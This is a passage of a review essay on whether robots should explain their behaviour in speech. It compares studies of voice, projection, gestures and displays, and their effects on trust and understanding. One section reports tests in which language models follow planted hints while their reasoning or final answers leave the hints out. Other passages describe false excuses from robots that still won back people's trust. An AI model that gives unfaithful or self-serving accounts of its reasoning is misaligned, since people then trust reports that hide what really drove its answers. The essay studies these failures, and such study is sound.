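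To test prediction, the researchers stopped each video just before the robot spoke and asked people whom it would address and what kind of remark it would make. People had an explanation with the answer masked for some videos and no explanation for others. They predicted about equally well with either type of explanation and with none.

With only 20 people and a few videos each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The task may also have been too hard for a paragraph to help with, since several remarks are often reasonable at the same point in a conversation. On recordings of real conversations in a shopping mall, the first choice of the best version of the network matched the recorded robot's behaviour only 64 per cent of the time. R5's observers had a much easier task, because six ranked goals account for everything it does.

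MIRIAM is a chat interface for operators of underwater vehicles, who can't see the vehicle during a mission. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) describe how an operator can type "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" and get a written reply. At first the reply might list two possible reasons, each with medium confidence: the vehicle is fixing its position by GPS, or it is moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again later, the program has more data and can give one reason with high confidence. It can also explain why the vehicle is *not* doing something, which R5's muttering handles badly.

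MIRIAM's reasons come from a human expert, who watched videos of missions and talked through the vehicle's behaviour. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree, which the program checks against whatever data has arrived from the vehicle. This method works with any control software, even when underwater communications are poor. However, a reply gives an expert's interpretation of the behaviour, which may differ from what happened in the vehicle's software.

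Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, evaluated these explanations with 21 people who worked on software for such vehicles. The participants watched three videos of an operator questioning MIRIAM, and rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations increased their understanding of how the vehicles worked and what they were doing. The average rating was 5.86 among the seven people who saw several brief reasons in each reply, 5.31 among the seven who saw several detailed reasons, and 5.00 among the seven who saw a single detailed reason.

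The brief reasons scored significantly higher than the other two styles. But the test appears to treat one person's ratings of three videos as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. More importantly, nobody scored the participants' understanding, and every participant saw explanations, so the ratings could show which style experts liked best but not whether explanations helped them understand the vehicles better.

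Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020), in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, later wrote that the explanations in this evaluation "marginally improved" operators' mental models. Showing even a marginal improvement requires a group without explanations, or at least the same test before and after. The participants had also rated their understanding of how the vehicles worked at 6.2 out of 7 beforehand, so they may have had little left to learn.

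*Explainable Autonomy* cites a more useful comparison from earlier research on MIRIAM, in which operators who had both the chat and a graphical map were more aware of the situation than operators with only the map. This suggests that written words can add to what a picture shows. But operators can know where a vehicle is and how its mission is going without knowing why it behaves as it does.

### Does naming the goals do the work?

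People could learn the designer's description of R5's goals from its diagram or voice, but not from its movements. Some of the names were revealing. Anyone who read or heard "Detect Human" had most of the answer to the question about the robot's task, and a strong hint about the lights. An accurate answer was worth 2 points, and the diagram raised the average score by only about 1.5 or 1.6, so in principle the whole improvement could have come from people learning the name of one drive.

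That would explain why the voice and the diagram had similar effects. It would also mean that neither was really necessary, because a cheap printed card with the six names might have worked nearly as well without interrupting anyone.

However, some evidence suggests that people need more than a name. The diagram lit up "Sleep" during R5's shutdowns, yet only one of the 23 people who saw this in the video connected it with the question about stopping. The question was ambiguous, but even after the rewording, only six of the 55 people at the science centre answered correctly. "Sleep" describes what the robot is doing without giving the reason. "Detect Human" is more helpful because it states a purpose. This fits the findings of Robb and colleagues, whose participants benefited from hearing why the robot had failed but not from a description of the failure.

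Timing may matter as well. A visitor can learn from a card that R5 sometimes looks for people, but a voice or a diagram can show that it is doing so now, while its lights are flashing. The experiments can't separate the benefit of the names from that of the timing, because everyone who got one also got the other.

They also can't rule out the possibility that any speech would have helped. A test could have R5 speak at the same moments and for just as long, but without giving useful information. Each time it changed drives, it might say "My tracks are made of rubber" instead of "I am looking for people." If observers understood R5 almost as well with the uninformative speech, the benefit would come mostly from the attention that speech attracts. Robb and colleagues found no sign that extra text helps by itself, but their participants had to read the text to continue. A sudden remark from a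 robot on the floor could have a much stronger effect on where people look.

A good experiment would compare four versions of R5: silent, silent with a card, speaking useless facts, and speaking its goals. By a standard power calculation, about 64 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. An online study using videos could easily recruit the 256 people needed.

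A video study would still have the problem of novelty. At the science centre, 46 of the 55 visitors said R5 made them curious, with equal numbers in the two groups, and most people are curious about a robot they have never seen. Love and colleagues excluded people who had already met their robot. The experiments therefore test a first encounter lasting a few minutes, when people have the most to learn and are most willing to listen. Someone who works beside R5 every day would soon know all six of its goals. They could then learn only R5's current goal from its voice, and they might be able to see that from its lights.

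## Is speech better than a display, a projection or a gesture?

R5's observers seemed to learn about as much from its voice as from its diagram, but Wortham and Rogers apparently compared results from different occasions. A direct comparison would show people the same robot doing the same thing and change only the channel. This is hard to arrange, because changing the channel usually changes the content too. If a robot drops a block and projects a red cross onto it, people learn which block caused the trouble. If it says "The block is too heavy", they also learn why. People might then understand the talking robot better only because it gave them a reason.

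### Gestures without words

Han, Phillips and Yanco tested gestures in an online experiment published in 2021. Their main report gives the number of participants as 366, while a companion analysis, *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020), gives it as 372. Everyone watched a video in which a robot called Baxter failed to hand over a cup that somebody had asked for. The cup was slightly out of reach, but nobody told the viewers this. Baxter either did nothing, turned its head towards the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm towards the cup. In half of the six versions, it also shook its head.

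People wanted an explanation whichever version they saw. They took the head shake to mean that Baxter was disobeying, and they found the purpose of the arm movement unclear. The head shake also made Baxter's behaviour seem more unexpected in every version.

The head shake's failure isn't surprising, because the gesture can mean either "I can't" or "I won't". Someone who wants the cup should push it closer in the first case, but that would be pointless in the second. A short sentence can easily distinguish the two.

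The companion analysis also covers the reasons 353 people gave for wanting an explanation. The most common, from 98 people, was that the failure wasn't what they had expected. Another 82 wanted to know whether the robot could do the task and would do it correctly. Forty-three wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 21 wanted to correct any mistake they had made. Those last two groups needed information they could act on, such as how far to move the cup.

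The experiment is good evidence that these gestures weren't enough, but none of the six versions included speech, so it can't show that a spoken sentence would have worked better.

### People preferred speech, but did they understand it better?

Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, added speech and projection, and ran their experiment in person. Twenty-four people stood across a table from Fetch, a robot with one arm and a movable head, while it put blocks on a tray. In each of four trials, Fetch moved two blocks successfully and then failed at its next attempt. It looked at the place where it had failed. Depending on the trial, it then did nothing more, moved its arm, projected an image onto the table or spoke. The images and sentences were:

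| Failure | Projected image | Spoken reason |
|---|---|---|
| The block was out of reach | A red arc at the limit of the arm's reach | "My arm cannot reach the block" |
| The block was too wide | Two red lines showing how far the gripper opens | "The block is too large" |
| The block slipped out of the gripper | A red cross on the block | "I was unable to grasp the block" |
| The robot detected a block that wasn't there | A red square where it had detected the block | "My camera is not working" |

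Each sentence went on to say that the robot would not be able to pick the block.

Speech scored much higher than the other channels on one question. After each trial, people rated from −3 to 3 how much they agreed that a person and a robot should explain the behaviour in the same way. Agreement was 2.46 points higher with speech than when Fetch only looked at the block, 2.25 points higher than with projection and 2.04 points higher than with the arm movement. Ngo and colleagues think this means that speech seemed more human-like. At the end of the session, people also agreed that robots should announce failures out loud, and they were slightly against non-verbal signals.

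These results are preferences and impressions, and nobody tested whether people knew why Fetch had failed. The closest measure of understanding was a score for how confusing, surprising and unpredictable the robot seemed. The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on that score (p = 0.09). The paper reports a significant difference between speech and looking alone for the missing block (p = 0.012). But *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (Ngo, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, uses a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, and there the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.07). Only six people saw each combination of failure and explanation, so the results for single failures are not very reliable.

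Projection got much the same ratings as the gestures. A few people said they had seen only an image and no explanation. They knew there was a projector but not what its images would look like. The experiment was too small to show that projection and gestures are equally good. Ngo calculated that detecting a small difference in how unexpected the robot seemed would take about 108 people.

The images and the sentences also gave people different information. The red cross added almost nothing, since everyone had just watched the block slip. The arc was more informative than its sentence, because anyone who understood it could see which of the other blocks were out of reach and how far they would have to move one to help. If the researchers had asked which blocks the robot could reach, projection might well have done better than speech.

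The explanation "My camera is not working" is also doubtful. Fetch had just found and picked up two blocks, so its camera evidently worked to some extent, and the supposed fault was that it detected a block where there was none. A listener who believed the explanation would expect Fetch to fail with every block. People can therefore prefer a spoken explanation and still learn something false from it.

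### Working out what a robot did earlier

Han and Yanco ran a much larger experiment, published in 2023, that did test whether people could work out the answer. Han, Williams and Yanco summarise it in *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (2022), a paper about the software it used. The 665 participants had to draw conclusions about a robot's past actions. They received a projection, a spoken account, a physical replay in which the robot repeated its movements, or a combination of these.

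| What people had to work out | What helped |
|---|---|
| Where the robot had picked up an object that it had misrecognised | Projection or speech gave more people a quick answer, but also left more people without one. The physical replay was slow but accurate. |
| Why the robot had made a detour | With projection alone, 60% worked it out. |
| Which section of a caddy the robot had wrongly put an object in | Speech alone gave people a quick answer. |

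All three channels together did best overall. Projection alone wasn't reliably helpful. Ngo and colleagues report that only half of the people given just the projection correctly answered the question about picking up the object. Participants' ratings of their trust and workload were inconclusive.

A detour is easier to show in a picture than to describe in words. Suppose a robot went around a box in a corridor, and someone has since taken the box away. The robot can project the box's outline onto the floor where it stood, along with the route the robot took, and a person will see at once that the route bends around the outline. In speech, the robot might say, "There was a box half a metre wide, two metres before the door and slightly to the left." The listener has to work out whose left the robot means, estimate two metres, and imagine both the box and a path around it. Han, Williams and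 Yanco note that words alone may not fully convey past behaviour, especially when the objects involved have gone, and that people often act out a movement while they describe it.

Words are efficient for picking out one of a few things that people can name, even when those things are locations. Speech worked well for indicating the section of a caddy. A caddy has only a few sections, so a phrase like "the middle section" is enough to identify one. But a route can bend anywhere by any amount, and most possible routes have no name, so a picture is better when the answer is a shape or an exact position.

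Even so, about 40 per cent of people did not work out from the projection why the robot took a detour. This may be partly because the projection shows an obstacle beside a route, and viewers have to infer that the robot turned because of the obstacle. The sentence "I went around a box that stood here" would state the reason, and the projection would show where "here" is. That may partly explain why the combination of all three channels did best, although people who got all three also had more chances to find the answer. The combination includes the slow physical replay, so someone in a hurry might still prefer one sentence.

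### Did a written summary lose because it used words?

The best-known result against explaining in words comes from *A tale of two explanations* (2019). Edmonds, Gao and colleagues taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. Opening a safety cap may require pushing it down while twisting. A viewer can't easily see the push in a video, so an explanation can supply information the viewer might miss.

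The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. The first group received no explanation. The second saw a symbolic display, a live diagram of the robot's plan made up of named actions such as "grasp", "push" and "twist". The third saw a haptic (touch-based) display, a picture of the gripper that changed from green to red as it applied more force. The fourth saw both displays together. The fifth read a short summary after each video, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

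People then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards they watched a new attempt with no explanation and predicted each next action from a list of eight, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The averages come from Edmonds and colleagues' supplementary data:

| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
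| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Haptic display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

People who saw the symbolic display, alone or with the haptic one, trusted the robot significantly more than people who read the summary (p = 0.030 and p = 0.022). Edmonds and colleagues conclude that a written summary is not an effective way to gain trust. They may be right, but all five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the robot's performance can't explain the difference in trust.

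The predictions are closer to a test of understanding. The summary raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with no explanation (p = 0.036), about two-thirds of the gain from both displays together. The 5-point gap between the summary and the combined display was not significant. Its 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −6 to 16 points, so the combined display could be much better than the summary or slightly worse.

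Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below 0.005. Only two results meet that threshold. People predicted better with the symbolic display (p = 0.004) and with both displays (p = 0.002) than with no explanation. The differences in trust and the benefit of the summary do not meet it.

The symbolic display was full of words, so the experiment also did not compare words with pictures. The haptic display relied on colour, and it was the only explanation that significantly improved neither trust nor prediction compared with no explanation. If anything, this result favours words, or at least named actions, over a picture of forces that most people don't know how to interpret.

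The summary had two other disadvantages. It came after the video, whereas the symbolic display named each action as the robot performed it. Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge that the summary and the display differed in timing and detail. Their example summary also gave the number of pushes and twists but not the order, even though the test asked people what would come next. People with the symbolic display saw the whole sequence, in much the same vocabulary as the answers they later chose from.

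A fairer comparison would test the symbolic display against a voice that says "grasp", "push" and "twist" at the right moments. No participant in this experiment heard such vocalisation. The result therefore supports giving explanations live and in order, but it does not show whether people should see them or hear them.

### When the content stays the same

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, came closer to changing only the form of the explanation. Their 213 online participants tried to cook perfect soft-boiled eggs in a simulated machine with six settings, such as the egg's weight and the altitude. Software recommended slightly wrong values, and people had up to five attempts to correct them. Each person cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one.

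The explanation showed which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. A third of the participants saw it as a bar chart, a third as a list of rules and a third as sentences. The rules and the sentences contained the same information. For example, a rule might give the range for the egg's mass as 70 to 74, while the matching sentence said to fine-tune the mass between 70 and 74.

People cooked 29 per cent of the eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54 per cent with one. The format of the explanation made no significant difference to this result or to any of the measures in the table. The first column combines the results of all three groups before they received an explanation.

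| Average | No explanation | Bar chart | Rules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed for a perfect egg (scored 0 to 4) | 2.39 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.82 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 56.8 |

The explanations gave people more to read but didn't significantly change overall workload on the NASA Task Load Index. Ratings of mental demand and effort fell, with effort going from 64.3 to 57.7. Practice may explain part of this drop and some of the extra perfect eggs, since the eggs without an explanation always came first. Practice shouldn't affect the comparison between formats, because all three groups did the two halves in the same order.

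The experiment does not establish that the format makes no difference. With 71 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two formats only if that difference was about half a standard deviation or larger, so it could have missed a smaller advantage. It also measured understanding by people's own opinion, although it measured their success with the eggs objectively.

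The task had little in common with watching a robot. Nothing moved, nobody spoke, and people could study the explanation for as long as they liked. The explanation was also closer to a hint than to an account of behaviour, because it showed roughly where the right settings were. The result therefore doesn't show whether speech would suit someone who is watching a robot's arm. But the three formats had nearly the same effect when they gave people the same facts at the same time. Some of the apparent differences between speech, projections and displays in the robot experiments may therefore be differences in what people were told and when.

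### Matching the content to the channel

The channels still differ in which facts they can convey easily. In *ProjecTA* (2026), a robot guided people on tours using speech, gestures and images projected onto the things it was describing. One of the 24 participants said the projection made it clear exactly which part of a scanner the robot meant. Another could guess what the robot intended by a gesture but said "it didn't pinpoint the target", and a few found its pointing skewed and relied on the projection instead.

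Projection also let the robot say less. It could refer to "this process" while showing an animated diagram, instead of describing the process. But several people wanted the robot to announce what it was about to show or do. These are opinions from a small group, though people are in a fairly good position to judge whether they knew which part the robot was talking about.

Together with the experiments on failures and replays, this suggests a rough division of labour:

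| What the person needs to know | Channel to try first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which object or spot the robot means | Projection | Pointing can be imprecise, and a description needs landmarks. |
| A boundary, an outline or a route | Projection, with a few words to say what the lines mean | Shapes are slow to describe, but some people don't recognise an unexplained image as an explanation. |
| One of a few places or things with names | Speech or text | A short phrase is enough. |
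| Why the robot did something, or whether it can't or won't | Speech or text | A picture leaves the reason to be inferred, and a gesture can fit several reasons. |
| Which step the robot is carrying out | A live diagram with labels, or possibly a voice | People can match each name to an action as it happens. |
| How exactly the robot moved | A physical replay | It is slow, but it leaves little to the imagination. |

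Some rows have better support than others. The row about routes is based on people's success at working out an answer. The row about reasons is based partly on the confusion that gestures caused and partly on the benefit that Robb and colleagues found in written reasons. No experiment has compared all these channels on all these kinds of content.

The best channel can also depend on the setting. Projection needs a clear surface and somebody looking at it. Ngo and colleagues mounted their projector on the ceiling above one table, but a robot that moves around a building would have to carry its own projector and find clear floor. A worker steering a trolley may do better with a spoken description of a route than with a perfect drawing of it, as multiple resource theory would predict, though the same worker might need the drawing if the workshop is noisy.

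Where people can both look and listen, the robot can divide the explanation between speech and images. Baxter could have projected an arc onto the table and said, "I can't reach past this line." People would have learned from the sentence that Baxter couldn't fetch the cup, which the head shake failed to convey, and they would have seen from the arc how far to move the cup.

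## Can a talking robot make people feel they understand when they do not?

Most people who watched Fetch liked hearing it speak, although its remark about a broken camera was probably untrue. Because words can persuade as well as inform, a talking robot might make people trust it, or feel that they understand it, faster than they learn how it works.

The experiments with R5 give some grounds for this worry. Wortham found that when people watched the robot on video, its voice made them much more confident in saying that they understood its behaviour, although their average accuracy never passed 59 per cent. This result led Wortham to suspect that talking robots deceive people more easily.

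The suspicion is a guess, because R5's phrases came from its planner and the experiments did not set out to deceive anyone. It is also hard to tell whether people were too confident. Someone who says "yes, I understand it" may only mean that they have got the gist, which could be true of a person who scores 59 per cent. To measure overconfidence, researchers need to put confidence and accuracy on the same scale. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each of ten predictions and gets six right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

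### An apology for a dropped egg

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) asked 21 people to make a pretend omelette with BERT2, a humanoid robot with a digital face. The robot handed them polystyrene eggs and then the salt. Each person worked with it three times, as if interviewing three candidates for kitchen assistant.

Candidate A was silent and dropped nothing. Candidate B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing one over. Candidate C did the same, but it could talk. It asked people if they were ready for each item, and when it dropped the egg it looked sad, apologised and said it would try something different. Working with C took about 50 per cent longer.

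Fifteen people gave the job to C, six chose A and nobody chose B. On a five-point scale, people trusted C (2.66) significantly more than B (2.00), which had made the same mistake. Their trust in C did not differ significantly from their trust in A (2.57), which had made no mistakes. People accepted poor speech recognition in exchange for conversation. C had trouble recognising speech in at least nine of the 21 sessions, and one man who preferred C had to say "yes" four times before it let go of the egg.

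Some of this preference was sensible. People knew from C's questions when to hold out a hand, and one participant said that the voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next". But the same person also said that the voice let them know when the robot "realized that he had dropped the egg". The robot hadn't realised anything, because Hamacher and colleagues had programmed both the drop and the apology in advance. People made this kind of mistake about the silent robot too. Another participant thought B could learn because its second handover seemed cleverer than its first, but this was also scripted.

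At the end, C asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. It accepted only "yes" or "no", and at least nine people seemed not to know how to answer. One wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. Another said no and thought the robot's face turned sad, though it wasn't programmed to react to the answer. A third tried "maybe", which the robot didn't recognise, then said yes, and later gave the job to A on the questionnaire. In Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), Hamacher says one participant lied to the robot. That may be a bit harsh if it refers to the person who said "maybe", who had first tried to give a more honest answer.

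The experiment shows that a robot can win people over without performing better. It can't show how much of the effect came from speech, because C had a sad face as well as a voice, and it didn't test what people understood.

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, separated the effect of a robot's movements from that of its words by keeping the words the same. Fifty men each talked with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. For half of them, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact. For the others, it said the same things without moving. After two good sessions, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices with illogical reasons.

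People's trust fell sharply with both versions. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that the robot's influence on their decisions fell by more than half, and that the loss of trust affected their decisions mainly when the robot was expressive. The bad session always came third, so some of the men may just have been getting tired of Pepper. Still, people seem willing to forgive a robot that drops one egg and apologises, but not one that produces a stream of nonsense. A talking robot can't persuade people of just anything, so the explanations to worry about are wrong ones that sound reasonable.

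### Does a more natural voice make people comply?

Romeo, Torre and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, had 60 people direct Pepper through a maze over a video call. Pepper recommended a direction at each junction, and a few of these led to dead ends. Half the people heard Pepper's standard voice, which is childlike and metallic, and the others heard a more natural, adult voice at the same speed. After a wrong turn, Pepper denied fault, blamed its sensors or promised to do better.

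Romeo and colleagues report that people followed the natural voice more often, even though they rated the standard one as more trustworthy. Their published counts give little support to the first claim:

| What Pepper did after a mistake | Recommendations followed, standard voice | Recommendations followed, natural voice |
|---|---|---|
| Denied fault | 145 of 180 (81%) | 141 of 157 (90%) |
| Blamed its sensors | 147 of 167 (88%) | 161 of 185 (87%) |
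| Promised to do better | 158 of 181 (87%) | 146 of 184 (79%) |
| All three combined | 450 of 528 (85%) | 448 of 526 (85%) |

Overall, people followed the two voices equally often. For voice, Romeo and colleagues report an increase of 0.76 in the log-odds of following the robot (p = 0.031). This nearly equals the gap in the first row, so it probably applies only to the robot that denied fault. The questionnaire showed no overall difference between the voices either. People rated the robot most competent when it used the standard voice and blamed its sensors. With only ten people in each of the six groups, a few unusual participants could produce patterns like these.

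Pepper said that its sensors "must have been wrong", but the researchers had chosen the dead ends in advance and a researcher was steering the robot. People who heard this false explanation went on following most of Pepper's advice, and across all the groups 53 of the 60 said that it had regained their trust. Pepper made an excuse in every group, so we can't tell whether the excuses helped, though they evidently didn't do much harm.

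*Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer sign of misplaced reliance. In its main experiment, 68 people played the game Battleship with a robot assistant that repeatedly gave bad advice. People were more likely to rely on the robot when it had a natural voice than a mechanical one, although the voice had no direct effect on trust. Becker and colleagues think that natural voices may not lead to over-reliance, and they note that such voices are easier to understand. But the robot's advice was repeatedly bad, so following it was a mistake.

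Both experiments compared one voice with another, so they are evidence about how a robot should sound, and only indirect evidence about whether it should talk at all.

### Do people notice their own trust changing?

Trust questionnaires work only if people know how much they rely on a robot. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) also measured behaviour. Sixty people played the video game Snake on a laptop while a small robot called Cozmo drove across a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever Cozmo entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet square on a map of space. The game couldn't be paused, so anyone who kept looking at the robot would play worse. Rosenthal and Carter took better play as a sign of greater trust.

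Each person saw three maps. Before each one, the experimenter told half the people that Cozmo "is programmed to avoid the comets", or the equivalent for that map. The experimenter told the others only to press the button if Cozmo hit the comets.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation tended to press more keys and lose fewer games. By the third map this advantage had disappeared. The change across maps was significant for both key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014). The differences on individual maps were not significant, and the explanation had no significant effect overall.

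In the questionnaires, people trusted Cozmo less after it made an error, but the explanation had no overall effect on their ratings. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes in trust. This is plausible, but the explanation's effect on the game was also weak, so there may have been little change to detect. People may also have looked away because they knew what to expect, which isn't quite the same as trusting the robot more. The explanation did seem to affect one rating, since people who had heard that Cozmo was supposed to avoid certain squares were especially likely to say it was malfunctioning when it entered them.

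Strictly speaking, the explanation was false. Cozmo followed fixed paths without sensing where it was on the map, and the researchers had deliberately routed two of each person's three paths through the forbidden squares. The false explanation may have led people to watch the robot less. This did no measurable harm here, since they reported errors just as quickly, and a couple of minutes' experience removed the effect. A human experimenter gave the explanation, so the result is evidence about explanations in general, not about talking robots in particular.

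### Why a false explanation can sound as good as a true one

A listener can judge whether an explanation makes sense and whether it fits what they have just seen. These checks probably helped people dismiss Pepper's illogical reasons, but they can't show whether an explanation is faithful. "My sensors must have been wrong" makes sense and fits a robot that has just driven into a dead end. It was false because a hidden person was steering the robot, and a participant would have had to discover that person to know.

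Language models can invent a plausible reason for nearly anything, but researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are real by introducing a known influence on its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

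In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4 per cent when the hinted answer was attributed to a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent when it was attributed to the professor, and only 35.5 per cent when it was attributed to the model's own earlier response.

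These percentages are rough. A second automatic method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. Young cites earlier work by Chen and others that found much lower rates, 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

These models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. A simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models are suppressing the information, though some answers may leave it out just to stay short. Either way, a robot would presumably speak the answer and not several pages of reasoning, so the person beside it would usually not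 hear about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention doesn't prove much, because the model may bring up the hint only when checking its answer at the end. The first point is partly right, since every explanation leaves something out. If R5 says it is backing away because something is too close, that is true even though it hasn't listed its six drives. But an omission can still mislead. Someone who reads a chemical argument for option C that doesn't mention the professor will expect the model to choose C again when the professor isn't there.

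### Can people predict a language model from its explanation?

An explanation that isn't fully faithful might still help people predict what the model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this property, called simulatability, with 28 people and the language model GPT-4, which they described to participants as a "robot".

Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, predicted its answer to a related question, and rated their confidence. For example, they might see its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predict its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They then did the task again, this time with GPT-4's explanation of the answer they had been shown.

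| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

People became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. They made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, an improvement of about two percentage points, on a task where random guessing would have been right about half the time. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points, so the true improvement could be zero.

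The results varied with the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts, accuracy rose from 76 per cent without the explanation to 82 per cent with it. When it changed one of the first question's assumptions, people did worse than chance both without the explanation (36 per cent) and with it (40 per cent).

Participants' notes help explain why. They did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. In other cases, a convincing detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of relying on a detail that did not determine the model's answer, and say that such details could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

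Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations can help people understand a model, but their results with people support this only weakly. Other language models gained much more from the explanations than people did on the same task, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. This suggests that the explanations contained useful information that people missed. But these models could apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often.

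People may also have grown more confident simply because they thought about each question twice, since they always saw the explanation on their second attempt. A group that repeated the task without an explanation would have shown how much this mattered. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that an explanation in words can raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

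### When is the confidence deserved?

People who have learned something should feel more confident. At the science centre, R5's diagram raised visitors' accuracy as well as their sense of understanding, so the stronger sense of understanding seems reasonable.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found a similar pattern with a virtual agent that helped people answer questions. Explainability correlated with trust in the agent (p < 0.0001) and with people's performance (p = 0.01), though a correlation can't show that the explanations caused the better performance. The experiment gave people the correct answer after each question, along with a running score, so they could learn when to trust the agent. A museum visitor can see whether a robot does what it announces, but isn't told whether the reason it gave was true.

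The science centre result also shows that a robot can make people confident without a voice. The diagram there was silent, and the visitors who felt they understood R5 were still wrong about much of it. The worry therefore applies to every kind of explanation, and there is only a little evidence that speech is worse. On video, the diagram hardly changed how many people felt they understood R5, whereas the voice greatly raised their confidence. These two results come from different experiments, so something else that differed between the experiments could explain the gap.

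A better test would give R5 true, false and empty explanations of the same length, and ask people to predict what it will do next. Suppose that people watch R5 shut down beside a bucket and hear one of these 11-word sentences:

| Explanation | What R5 says |
|---|---|
| True | "I shut down beside obstacles so that nobody trips over me." |
| False | "I shut down when driving has made my motors too hot." |
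| Empty | "I shut down because shutting down is what I do now." |

The researchers would then describe two new situations in which R5 has been awake for a long time. In one it has been driving hard and is now in the middle of an empty floor, and in the other it has been crawling slowly along a wall. The true explanation correctly implies that R5 will shut down only by the wall, while the false one implies that it will shut down only on the empty floor. For each prediction, people would say how sure they were, from 50 to 100 per cent, so that the researchers could compare their confidence with the share they got right. Another group would watch R5 in silence.

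If the true explanation raised confidence and accuracy by similar amounts, there would be no cause for worry. The false one would probably raise confidence and lower accuracy. That result would mainly measure how much damage a false explanation can do. It wouldn't show that the listeners were gullible, because it is reasonable to believe a plausible statement when you have no cause for doubt. The empty explanation would best test whether talking itself makes people feel they understand when they do not. It gives people nothing to base a prediction on, so if they still became more confident than the silent group, the extra confidence would have to come from the robot having offered a reason at all.

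To test whether speech has an effect that text does not, other groups would read the same three sentences on a screen. With 64 people in each of the seven groups, the study would need 448 participants, which is feasible online. The researchers could also let everyone watch R5 for another ten minutes and then repeat the questions. Cozmo's observers needed only a couple of trips to catch up with those who had heard an explanation, but they could see Cozmo break its supposed rule. R5 shuts down only occasionally, and always next to something, so a visitor who believed the story about hot motors might watch for a long time without seeing anything to contradict it.

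## When should a robot speak, and how much should it say?

A designer who has chosen to have a robot explain itself in words still has to decide when it should speak and how much it should say, and to work out who is listening. Even a true explanation doesn't help someone who already knows it or can't hear it. R5's reason for shutting down is useful to a visitor who has just seen its lights go out, but annoying to a museum guard who has heard it forty times.

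### Waiting for a surprise

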